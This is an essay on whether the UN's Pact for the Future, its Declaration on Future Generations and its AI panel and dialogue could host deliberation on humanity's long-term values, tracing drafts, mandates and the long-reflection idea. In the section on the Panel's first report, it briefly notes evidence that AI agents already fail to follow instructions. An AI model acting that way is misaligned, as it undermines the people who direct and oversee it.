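# Whether the UN's Pact for the Future, Declaration on Future Generations and AI bodies could convene deliberation on humanity's long-term values

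## The 2024 Summit of the Future and what deliberating on long-term values would involve

Heads of state and government met for the Summit of the Future at United Nations Headquarters in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. On the first day the UN's member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a political commitment on subjects from hunger to outer space. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, on digital technology and artificial intelligence, and the Declaration on Future Generations, on the needs and interests of people not yet born. In August 2025 the General Assembly followed up the Compact with resolution 79/325, which created two AI bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts who write an annual assessment and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. The Secretary-General has also proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations but has not filled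 the post.

Over roughly the same years, a small group of philosophers has argued that humanity should one day spend a very long time working out what it ultimately values before doing anything irreversible. They have written little about who would convene this deliberation. The UN is an obvious candidate because nearly every state belongs to it. Few authors have asked directly whether its new mandates (a mandate is a task that a resolution or the UN Charter gives to a UN body or official) would allow it to do so, and much of the answer has to come from the documents themselves. It depends on their legal status and on what a deliberation about values would require of its convener.

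### How the summit came about

In a 2020 declaration, adopted as the UN turned 75, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres to recommend ways of meeting current and future challenges. He responded during the Covid-19 pandemic with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). The report proposed, among other things, a Summit of the Future, which he hoped would build a consensus "on what our future should look like" and how to secure it.

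Taken alone, that phrase invites discussion of ends, but Guterres is more guarded elsewhere in the report. He divides international cooperation into a "what" and a "how". He finds many of the objectives (the "what") already in the anniversary declaration and in the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the programme of development goals that states agreed in 2015, and he asks governments to get on with strategies for achieving them. He also takes the UN's fundamental values, among them peace, justice and human dignity, to be present in every culture and religion. A summit planned on those premises has plenty to negotiate but rather few goals or values to reconsider.

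Guterres sketched seven tracks for the summit and hoped that the last, on succeeding generations, would lead to a declaration. Two other suggestions came closer to creating a permanent place for discussion. One was the envoy, and the other was a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a principal UN organ that supervised territories on their way to independence until it suspended its work in 1994. He invited states to consider making the Council a "deliberative forum" that would act on behalf of succeeding generations and could advise on the long-term governance of the global commons, areas such as the high seas that no state owns. In a United Nations policy brief published between the report and the summit, he kept the envoy and the declaration and added a dedicated intergovernmental forum, where states would advance the declaration and share good practice.

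The summit took place a year later than Secretary-General António Guterres had first suggested. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which governments adopted there, has five chapters: sustainable development and its financing; international peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; youth and future generations; and the reform of global governance. These contain 56 actions, each with a headline promise, some reasons and a list of things that governments "decide to" do. The chapter on youth and future generations has only four actions, and all four headlines concern children and young people. People not yet born are covered in the second annex, the Declaration on Future Generations. None of the 56 headlines mentions the Trusteeship Council. The policy brief had proposed a forum, but governments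 instead agreed in the Declaration to hold one high-level meeting.

The Pact was adopted by consensus, which in UN practice means that nobody insisted on a vote. According to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and some others had proposed a last-minute amendment on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and the primacy of intergovernmental deliberation, in effect playing down the role of civil society and business. "Deliberation" there meant talks among governments, a narrower sense than political theorists give the word. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly's President had also encouraged governments to save further views on the texts for a later debate, and he reminded them of this when it opened. The absence of a vote is therefore fairly weak evidence that 193 governments agreed about the contents, let alone the values behind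 them.

### What a resolution binds, and whom

Legally, the Pact is resolution 79/1 of the General Assembly, the UN organ in which every member state has one vote. The United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the draft that the Assembly's President submitted two days before the summit, contains a single line by which the Assembly "adopts" the whole text and its annexes. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future document*, a page on the organisation's website, describes the result as the most wide-ranging international agreement in decades. The word "agreement" is fair in its everyday sense, but the Pact is not a treaty.

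A treaty binds a state under international law because the state has consented to it, normally by signing and ratifying it. The Pact is a General Assembly resolution, which states do not ratify. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter empower the Assembly to discuss and recommend, whereas Article 25 obliges members to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. A government that ignores the Pact therefore breaks a promise, and may lose some reputation, but does not break international law unless the promise repeats a duty it already has under a treaty. One such treaty is the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose temperature goal governments reaffirmed in the Pact.

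Non-binding General Assembly resolutions can still matter a great deal. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is one, and in 1966 states put most of its content into two treaties. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can sometimes supply evidence of a rule of customary international law. Resolutions take a long time to gain legal force in these ways, but the UN doesn't need that force to convene people. The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, creates subsidiary bodies, schedules its own meetings and gives tasks to the Secretary-General. The fact that its resolutions don't bind states is therefore a smaller obstacle to convening people than it looks.

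The commitments in the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) depend on the verbs used and whom they address. In the closing paragraph, governments "take note of" the proposal to appoint an envoy. They "decide" to convene a high-level plenary meeting of the General Assembly on future generations during its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and "request" the Secretary-General to present a report on implementation for that meeting.

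"Decide" is enough to schedule the meeting, because the Assembly controls its own calendar and needs nobody else's consent. "Request" sounds polite but works as an instruction, because under Article 98 of the Charter the Secretary-General performs the functions that the Assembly entrusts to him. "Take note of" is neutral and signals neither approval nor disapproval, according to the United Nations' *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a one-sentence draft that the United Nations library records as adopted by the Assembly in decision 55/488 on 7 September 2001. The Assembly was reiterating an older position, so the drafters of 2024 presumably knew what they were choosing. They neither backed the envoy nor blocked the post, and campaigners were still asking for one a year later in *Why a UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, from the School of International Futures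 (SOIF), a non-profit that works on foresight.

In the Pact, governments use "decide" in two ways. Under Action 1, they "decide to" remove all obstacles to sustainable development and to refrain from economic coercion. This is a pledge about how states will behave, and no UN organ can make them keep it. When governments decide to hold a meeting of the General Assembly, the decision takes full effect. To create a mandate for convening people on long-term values, they would need to "decide" that a UN body will do this or "request" that it do so. "Welcome", which they used for the results of the 2023 climate conference, expresses approval without requiring any action.

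### The long reflection

The best-known version of the idea of a collective pause for thought comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Ord proposes a strategy in three phases, and *What is existential security* reproduces the outline. Humanity would first reach existential security, "a place of safety" where existential risk is low and stays low. In the second phase, the Long Reflection, people would take their time considering which possible future is best and would put off irreversible steps. Only then would they set about achieving humanity's potential.

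William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, proposes the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) out of concern about value lock-in, the possibility that one set of values, good or bad, gains control and persists for an extremely long time. His long reflection is a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people can keep arguing about the good life and the best kind of society. He therefore advises keeping society open to moral change. A reviewer in Prospect approves, and gives more weight to what he calls meta-values, such as reason and empathy, than to any verdict on a particular moral question.

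MacAskill set out the reasoning in interviews before either book appeared, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the passages. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally deep mistakes without seeing them. Some choices, such as how to settle other star systems, may be impossible to reverse. Humanity might last for billions of years, and ten thousand years is only a hundred-thousandth of one billion. MacAskill compares a delay of that length to a few minutes' thought before choosing a career. He therefore imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for ten thousand years, or, in another interview, perhaps a million. Meanwhile, they should have "as little locked in as possible" and should not commit themselves to one way of doing moral philosophy.

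MacAskill acknowledges that the argument depends on people being able to make at least some progress in moral philosophy. Someone who thinks that values are only preferences, which discussion cannot improve, has much less reason to wait. In MacAskill's account, the participants might also conclude that they cannot resolve certain fundamental questions and settle on a compromise, with one part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss.

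Neither MacAskill nor the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, names an institution to organise this deliberation. MacAskill says that the structure needs much more work, and the institute's research agenda includes the question of how to implement a long reflection. But the conditions they set would require a convener. A reflection of this kind fails if any one group takes an irreversible step while the others are still talking, so somebody has to get every group to commit to holding back. MacAskill also wants people with different values to find an aim they can all support, which means somebody has to bring them together. He rejects telling AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first, so somebody must also set out how people reach a judgement.

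On Ord's sequence, nobody could hold the long reflection now. World leaders opened the Pact by acknowledging "rising catastrophic and existential risks", which puts humanity in his first phase. A UN body could conceivably host a smaller, earlier discussion of ends that closes off as few options as possible. One reason to hold it early comes from an essay by Lukas Gloor, which MichaelA quotes at length. Gloor objects to arguments that leave moral questions to wiser descendants. If careful and compassionate people end up in control, he writes, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures; the ones to fear are those in which events pass a point of no return before anybody has reflected. He concludes that people should work directly on preventing the worst outcomes. His argument seems to me to count equally against postponing all deliberation until the world is safe.

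In a later interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said of a world that humans share with trillions of AI beings, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

### Coordination, assessment and deliberation

Much of what international bodies do about the future is coordination or assessment. Both can look like deliberation, but only deliberation opens the purpose itself to discussion. For example, two neighbours who share a washing machine coordinate when they agree that one will use it on Mondays and the other on Thursdays. Their plans now fit together, though they haven't discussed what either plan is for. Assessment means gathering and judging evidence without making a recommendation, as when a surveyor reports that the building's roof will leak within five years and leaves the owners to choose what to do. The residents deliberate when they spend several evenings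 discussing whether the courtyard should be for parking, a garden or children's play, listen to each other's reasons, and in some cases change their minds.

Governments coordinate when they make their AI safety rules compatible, and scientists assess when they estimate what AI systems can do. Either activity may inform a deliberation, but doing more of it does not amount to deliberating. Negotiation, the UN's most familiar activity, also differs from deliberation, because delegates trade concessions on instructions from their governments and can reach a deal without anyone changing their mind.

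### Five requirements for a convener

The most useful practical standard comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Claudia Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* (2020) sets out eleven principles for processes such as citizens' juries, in which a public authority brings together a representative group of ordinary people to study a problem and recommend what to do. She and her colleagues drew the principles from close to 300 cases, earlier lists of principles and practitioners' advice. Several concern conduct, such as publishing the materials or protecting participants' privacy, and any organiser could adopt them without being told to. The rest, together with the literature on the long reflection, yield five requirements that a mandate can grant or withhold: a subject that includes ends as well as means, participants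 beyond government delegations, enough time, freedom to leave questions open, and a recipient with a duty to consider the result.

The OECD list is a poor guide to choosing the subject of deliberation. Under its first principle, the task should be clear, linked to a defined public problem and phrased as a neutral question. That suits a city with a traffic problem, but an inquiry into what is ultimately valuable has no such defined problem. A narrower question about ends, such as which decisions people alive now should leave to later generations, would partly resolve this. A remit to find the best way to reach goals that governments have already set would not count as deliberation on long-term values, however far into the future the goals reach.

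The choice of participants matters because a delegate under instructions cannot change position just because someone else made a good argument. Chwalisz wants random selection, adjusted so that the group matches the population, with pay and childcare for those who could not otherwise attend. In his 2021 United Nations report, Guterres also wanted to include voices beyond states, but he listed parliaments, cities, companies, universities, faith groups and similar bodies, whose representatives often have their own organisation's position to defend. A convener would meet the requirement on participants weakly by giving such groups a real right to speak, and fully by seating people who answer to no organisation. The Assembly's principle of an equal voice for each of 193 states does not help, since it gives Tuvalu's values as much weight as India's.

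The OECD recommends at least four full days of deliberation in person, unless the organisers can justify fewer, with breaks for reading and reconsidering. Chwalisz's reason is that most policy problems are complex. Questions about ends are hardly simpler, so they need at least four days. That is very short compared with ten thousand years, and a process that met repeatedly and could revise its earlier conclusions would come closer to what Ord and MacAskill have in mind.

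Both traditions aim for agreement, which makes it harder to leave questions open. Chwalisz wants participants to find common ground for joint recommendations, and UN diplomats work towards a text that nobody will block, which tends to blur their differences. For long-term values, a clear record of disagreement may be more valuable, because a premature consensus is itself a small form of lock-in. The OECD principle on integrity helps by giving an arm's-length team, separate from the commissioning authority, the final say on how to run the process. Governments could then set the question without steering participants towards a convenient answer.

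Finally, some body must be obliged to reply to the participants. Under the OECD principles, the commissioning authority publicly commits to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and reports regularly on those it accepts. The UN can already do part of this by requesting a report for the Assembly to consider at a fixed meeting. At that meeting, however, governments could simply "take note of" the result, which expresses neither approval nor disapproval. To meet the requirement, a mandate would have to oblige the recipient to answer in substance and give reasons. Even that would carry less weight than in the cases on which the OECD principles are based, because a city council can usually carry out a recommendation it accepts, whereas the Assembly can mostly only recommend it to governments.

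## The view that the UN's AI panel and dialogue only assess and coordinate

The two AI bodies are further along than the other proposals that came out of the summit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) released its first report on 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) met for the first time in Geneva five days later. On a plain reading of their founding documents, the Panel assesses evidence, the Dialogue helps governments coordinate, and the General Assembly has asked neither to consider what humanity should ultimately want, so neither is likely to discuss values much.

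CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the Panel's mandate as assessing the science of AI rather than prescribing policy, and the Panel's co-chairs describe it in much the same way. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding argument about the Dialogue, or to have applied either argument to long-term values. This section therefore has to build those arguments from the UN texts, beginning with the Global Digital Compact, in which governments first promised to create the two bodies.

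### Objective 5 of the Compact

The fifth of the Compact's five objectives is about AI, and diplomats changed its title several times in 2024. In the UN's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the title was "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". In the UN's *Global Digital Compact Rev.1*, the aim was to strengthen "international governance" of these technologies, and the UN's *Global Digital Compact rev. 2* (2024) put AI first and the other technologies second. The final text, the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, omits the other technologies, and governments undertake to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity".

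A title decides very little, but the changes to this one suggest a narrower aim. Governing a technology for humanity requires somebody to work out what is good for humanity, whereas governments can enhance international governance just by improving the arrangements they already have. Negotiators kept the phrase "for the benefit of humanity", but Objective 5 does not commit governments to asking what that benefit would be.

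Under this title, governments commit to assess where AI is heading and what it implies, make their approaches to governing it compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. The first commitment is assessment and the second is coordination. Governments intend to coordinate by sharing best practices, which presupposes some agreement about what a good practice achieves. Capacity-building is a form of aid, and oversight is a safeguard whatever the purpose of the system.

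### What the Assembly asked the Panel to do

The General Assembly carried out the Compact's promise on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It adopted the text without a vote, according to the General Assembly's library record. The preamble confines both bodies to the non-military domain. This is a large exclusion for a discussion of long-term values, because some of the choices that would be hardest to reverse concern war, and because a group could lock in its values by imposing them by force. The Panel's first report accordingly leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where that use touches the military domain.

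In paragraph 1 the Assembly gives the Panel the task of assessing the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Members serve in their personal capacity for three years. Each year they write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, which they present at the Dialogue, and they may add thematic briefs. They also update the Assembly up to twice a year.

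These terms keep the Panel away from questions about what goals to pursue. The members work from existing research, so their task doesn't include convening a citizens' assembly and reporting its conclusions. They study the effects of AI, not which effects people ought to want. The word "non-prescriptive", familiar from the UN's climate panel, means they can tell governments that a measure will probably produce a certain result, but not that governments should aim for that result. For example, the Panel has reported that machine translation into Tigrinya has rendered smallpox as syphilis, but it cannot tell governments how much public money a language with seven to nine million speakers deserves.

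The membership rules suit the same purpose. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 names to the Assembly, which appoints them. He must seek outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly voted to appoint the first members in February 2026. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

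The panel's members are in one respect better placed than diplomats to deliberate, because they answer to no government. But the Secretary-General chooses them for their knowledge of AI. Although that knowledge qualifies them to judge evidence, it gives them no more authority than anyone else to decide what is ultimately worth pursuing.

### What the Assembly asked the Dialogue to do

The Dialogue is harder to classify. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" take part, and paragraph 4 describes it as a platform for discussing international cooperation, sharing best practices, and holding "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" on AI governance. That description could cover almost anything, but the same sentence gives the discussions a purpose, which is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close the digital divides between and within countries.

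This clause is probably the best textual evidence for the narrow view. The Sustainable Development Goals come from the 2030 Agenda, and most of their targets are due that year. A meeting held to help AI serve those goals can debate how to achieve them, but the goals themselves were set elsewhere. The time horizon is also short. The Dialogue will have met at most five times by the end of 2030, whereas the questions that Ord and MacAskill want people to consider concern centuries or longer. The resolution also does not mention future generations. The Assembly recalls the Pact and the Compact in the preamble, but not the Declaration on Future Generations.

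Paragraph 4 goes on to list seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, especially in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

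Most of these items start from a goal that governments already share and invite discussion of how to reach it. Interoperability is coordination, as it was in the Compact. Human rights are values, but the resolution refers to respecting, protecting and promoting them, which treats the list of rights as settled. Only the item on the implications of AI, paragraph 4(c), is open enough to challenge the narrow view.

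The format leaves little room for reflection. The Dialogue always meets alongside another UN event. In Geneva this was the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, and in 2027 it will be a forum on science and technology in New York. The organisers have at most two days for a plenary, a high-level segment for governments, the presentation of the Panel's report and the thematic discussions. The OECD's standard for citizens' deliberation is at least four full days, which would fill two years of Dialogues even if they were devoted entirely to deliberation.

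The Dialogue ends with a summary written by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. It is their account of what people said, which governments don't negotiate and nobody has to answer. The Assembly also decided that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Compact. So even the one agreed text the process may produce will be a list of priorities for governance.

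### What negotiators changed

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated negotiations on the resolution, which ran from January to August 2025. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists the main dates up to July. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set out the ideas that emerged from the first consultations. The co-facilitators issued a complete first draft on 19 March, as CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported.

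That draft gave the Panel a wider task. According to the wording reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC, 2025), the Panel would have assessed AI's capabilities, risks and impacts through "timely and adaptive outputs", and identified gaps in capacity and "model biases". Looking for biases in models would have come fairly close to asking whose outlook AI systems reflect, but negotiators removed that duty. In the next draft, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Panel's members would have been chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, ten elected from states' nominees and ten appointed by the Secretary-General. The committee was also dropped.

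By June the text was much shorter. Three later drafts can be compared with the final one: the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (rev2) of 4 June, the third revision (rev3) of 24 June and the fourth (rev4) of 17 July.

| | Rev2 | Rev3 | Rev4 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Mentions only that the Compact is non-military | Resolution focuses on non-military AI | Activities of both bodies also limited to non-military AI | As in rev4 |
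| Disclosure of Panel members' interests | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Purpose of the Dialogue | Development goals and digital divides | Same | Same | Same |
| Subjects of the Dialogue | Six | Seven, with open-source AI added | Seven | Seven |
| Agreed text to follow the Dialogues | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A separate resolution on AI governance | A declaration that stakeholders could endorse | "Common understandings" among governments |

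The row on the agreed text shows that negotiators considered stronger outcomes and settled for a weaker one, which supports the narrow view. In rev3, governments were heading for a full Assembly resolution on AI governance. In rev4, this became a declaration that companies and civil-society groups could have endorsed alongside states. The final version keeps only the consultations, with contributions from stakeholders taken into account. The support is limited, though, because the declaration would also have dealt with "priority areas for international AI governance", and the adopted text is still a little more ambitious than the chapter in rev2.

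Successive drafts became more restrictive on military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the new clarification on this point among rev3's main additions, and rev4 extended the limit from the resolution to all the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. But the Dialogue's purpose and the wording of paragraph 4(c) did not change after rev2.

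It is mostly impossible to tell who wanted which change, because the published drafts don't attribute their wording to delegations. The positions of outside organisations are better documented, though the documents don't show who succeeded in influencing the text. CCIA (2025), an association of technology and telecommunications companies, asked for definitions of the two bodies that would "maximize their flexibility". ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) gave the co-facilitators comments from organisations and individuals who had worked on the Compact. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, drew on nuclear, aviation and climate bodies to suggest a design that would help countries reach a common understanding of AI's capabilities and risks.

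### The Panel's first report

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) shows how the Panel understands its task. The members first met in March 2026 and published the report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the UN (2026), the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, expects the Panel to present it at the second Dialogue in New York that May.

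The findings cover seven domains: the science and trajectory of AI; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. Ressa's three main points to journalists were that progress isn't slowing, power is concentrating and nobody can guarantee control.

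The figures behind the Panel's findings run to about May 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China holds another 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions, and it reports mounting evidence of cases where they already fail to. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may not have firm evidence until it is too late to act on it.

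Journalists at the launch kept asking for recommendations. One, from Al Jazeera, wanted to know why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from the news agency AFP, pointed out that decades of climate science without recommendations had not worked. In the UN's automatic transcript of the event, Ressa replies that the report is non-prescriptive "by design" and that this is why governments can use it "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Bengio's answer was more philosophical:

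> "there's truth and there's preferences, like values, wishes."

He added that the truth suffers when gathering evidence is mixed with discussing what people want, and gave the political wrangling over the summaries of the UN's climate panel as an example. He said the UN had therefore separated the two. This is the clearest statement of the narrow view of the Panel, and it comes from one of the two people who lead it.

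Bengio described the Dialogue as a political body whose mandate is to find convergence among states on policy, which is coordination. But his division of labour also implies that people will discuss preferences and values somewhere, and the Dialogue is the only UN body besides the Panel that he had in view. Ressa went further and told the journalists that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". Under the resolution, however, the Dialogue ends in a co-chairs' summary and prescribes nothing. In prepared remarks recorded in the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres said only that the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action". His phrase leaves out the stage between evidence and action at which people would ask what the action is for.

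Evidence and preferences are also less clearly separated in the report than they were at the press conference. The Panel calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of whole systems "the most urgent governance shift required", and says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer products. Both statements are hard to distinguish from recommendations, but they concern the means to goals that the Panel takes for granted: that children should be safe, elections should be honest and poorer countries should share in the gains. Few readers will want to dispute these goals.

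### Whose values, according to the Panel

The Panel reports on the values that AI systems already carry. It finds that systems optimised for engagement and scale "are not neutral" and mainly embed the cultural assumptions of English speakers and the global North. It cites evidence that large language models reflect their creators' ideology, and a study across 37 countries in which models gave better ratings to states with tighter media control. More inclusive AI would require, among other changes, a different balance in who "develops, defines, owns, and governs" the systems.

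All of this concerns whose values AI does follow, and the report contains almost nothing on whose values it should follow. The closest it comes is a sentence in the security chapter, where alignment concerns arise when AI behaviour diverges from "human goals and values". The phrase treats humanity as having one set of goals, although the Panel's own chapter on culture shows that it does not. The members may have lacked time, and one of them, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, could have written a passage on the question. But the omission also fits the Panel's mandate, because a summary of existing research can describe the question of which conflicting values should prevail but cannot settle it.

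Social scientists have surveyed moral attitudes in many countries. If the Panel judged that this existing research bore on the impacts of AI, it could write a thematic brief on where people's values agree and conflict, and remain well within paragraph 1. The briefs it has planned so far cover the environment, child safety, governance instruments and several sectors. A brief on values would still be assessment, but it would be useful to anyone who later organised a deliberation.

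In the last chapters of its report, the Panel looks beyond its present role. It calls the existing summits and conferences on AI "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests a UN-based platform as one promising home for a continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. It also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which leaves governments to decide whether to give it any.

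### The "ethical" and "cultural" implications of AI

Paragraph 4(c) is the only part of the text that could contradict the narrow view. It includes the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI among the Dialogue's topics, and ethics includes the question of what is worth pursuing.

Supporters of the narrow view can reply that the subject of 4(c) is the implications of AI, so ethics enters as something that AI affects. On this reading, delegates might discuss whether hiring software treats women fairly, or whether chatbots will speed up the loss of small languages. They would judge these effects by standards that governments already accept, and would do so to serve the development goals, because the purpose clause covers the whole list. The neighbouring items, on capacity gaps and compatible rules, are practical. The drafting history also weakly supports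 this reading. Negotiators left the wording of 4(c) unchanged after rev2 while rewriting much of the text around it. Some governments were worried enough about sovereignty to propose a last-minute amendment to the Pact, and they would probably have objected if they had thought that 4(c) opened their citizens' ultimate values to international discussion.

The wider reading rests on the fact that nobody can describe a technology's ethical implications without some idea of what matters. The development goals help in some cases, such as judging whether an AI system widens a gap in health care. But they do not help decide whether it is a loss if people come to prefer artificial companions to friends, or whether the present generation may build systems that its descendants cannot switch off. Both are ethical implications of AI, and discussing them would soon raise the question of what kind of life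 and society people want to preserve. The Assembly also introduced its list of seven subjects with "including", so the list is not exhaustive.

The wider reading of what the Dialogue may discuss seems better. It gives the word "ethical" its ordinary meaning, and the purpose clause sets out what the discussions should contribute to without barring delegates from examining that purpose. A session on which decisions about AI the present generation should leave to later ones would fall within 4(c), and a government would find it hard to argue otherwise. The claim that the Dialogue can only coordinate is therefore too strong.

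But paragraph 4(c) only allows the subject to come up. The Assembly has not asked anyone to reach a view on it, gather opinions from outside the meeting or return to it the following year, and the time limit and the unanswered summary apply to this item too. In practice, much depends on the two co-chairs, because paragraph 7 lets them identify the main topics of each Dialogue. Co-chairs interested in long-term values could put them on the programme in New York without a new resolution, and could expect perhaps an afternoon of discussion.

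## The view that the Declaration on Future Generations already permits a discussion of values

The Declaration is a more promising basis for discussing humanity's long-term values at the UN than the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. It concerns everyone who will ever be born, it has no 2030 deadline, and in it governments promise to foster dialogue between generations, cultures and religions. Its supporters present it mainly as a way to make better policy, and none of them seems to have argued in print that it already allows a discussion of ultimate ends. That case has to rest on the Declaration's wording, its earlier drafts and what UN officials wrote during the negotiations.

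### What a convener could rely on

The Declaration's preamble defines future generations as all the generations still to come who "will inherit this planet". According to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, the definition is identical to that in the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, a statement by legal experts. It has no end date, so it covers people born in ten thousand years as well as those born in 2040. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), a set of questions and answers for UN staff from 19 UN bodies, calls the number of such people "possibly infinite". It also mentions a narrower usage, in which duties to the future are what people owe to their children and grandchildren. The Declaration's wording doesn't fit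 that usage, because a grandchild who is already alive belongs to the present generations. The definition's only real limit is the phrase "this planet". Read literally, it excludes anybody living elsewhere, and settling other star systems is one of the irreversible choices that worry MacAskill.

The Declaration's ten guiding principles cover peace and international law, human rights, prosperity, solidarity between generations, the environment, science and technology, gender equality, disability, racism and the multilateral system. The fourth is the most useful to a convener, because in it governments call intergenerational solidarity and dialogue "an indispensable part of the foundation for the prosperity of future generations". In the preamble, they recognise a need to take this dialogue into account when they make policy. In the sixth principle, they ask for the "responsible and ethical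 use" of science, technology and innovation.

The thirteen commitments are policy pledges on subjects from migration to health care. In the fifth, governments promise to honour cultural diversity and to "foster intercultural and interreligious dialogue". Religions are among the oldest settings in which people discuss what life is for, and it would be hard to hold a serious meeting between them without discussing it.

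Two of the nine actions are also relevant. In the sixth, governments promise to work with civil society, academia, scientists and companies on "innovative, long-term and forward-thinking ideas". In the third, on national accounts, they encourage measures of progress that "complement and go beyond gross domestic product". Somebody has to decide what counts as progress before anyone can measure it, which requires a view about where a society should be heading.

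Together, these passages permit a wide range of discussion. Governments have promised dialogue across ages, cultures and faiths, and cooperation with outside groups on long-term ideas, for the sake of people who may live centuries from now. No clause bars participants from discussing ultimate goals. The Declaration also lacks the Dialogue's most limiting restriction, that discussions must contribute to the development goals.

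The Declaration is much less clear about whose job any of this is. The nine actions complete a sentence that begins with "we will implement", and "we" are the governments. The UN appears only in the last three actions. It is to support states "upon their request" and make its own working culture more future-oriented. Governments also recognise "the important advisory and advocacy role" that it should play with respect to future generations, but this does not instruct anyone to do anything.

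The United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), the policy brief Guterres issued between his report and the summit, had already used the phrase for the envoy, who "would not be operational" but would have advisory and advocacy functions. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) quotes the UN's own tracker, which lists the envoy's appointment as "temporarily on hold", so the role belongs for now to the organisation as a whole.

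Deliberation differs from advice, which offers expertise, and from advocacy, which promotes an existing cause. Still, a conscientious adviser on the interests of future generations, who cannot be consulted, has good reason to consult widely among people alive today. Convening a discussion would be a reasonable way to carry out the role, although governments did not mention it.

### From the zero draft to the adopted text

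The ambassadors of the Netherlands and Jamaica, Yoka Brandt and Brian Wallace, co-facilitated the negotiations. They issued the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* on 26 March 2024, then three revisions: *REV1* in May, *REV2* in July and *REV3* in August. The passages relevant to a discussion of values changed as follows.

| | Zero draft, March | Rev2, July | Adopted text, September |
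|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | "Rights" of future generations to thrive | "Opportunity" for future generations to thrive | As in rev2 |
| Health | "Guarantee the rights of future generations" | "Protect the right of future generations" | "Protect the right", without saying that future generations hold it |
| Dialogue between cultures | Intercultural, "to ensure tolerance" | Interreligious dialogue added; aim is "mutual understanding, tolerance and inclusion" | No stated aim; return of cultural property added |
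| Climate justice | "Guarantee" it | Note its importance "for some" | As in rev2 |
| UN support for governments | Unconditional | Only on request | Only on request |
| Envoy (an option in the drafts) | "Encourage" the appointment | "Request" it | "Take note of" the proposal |
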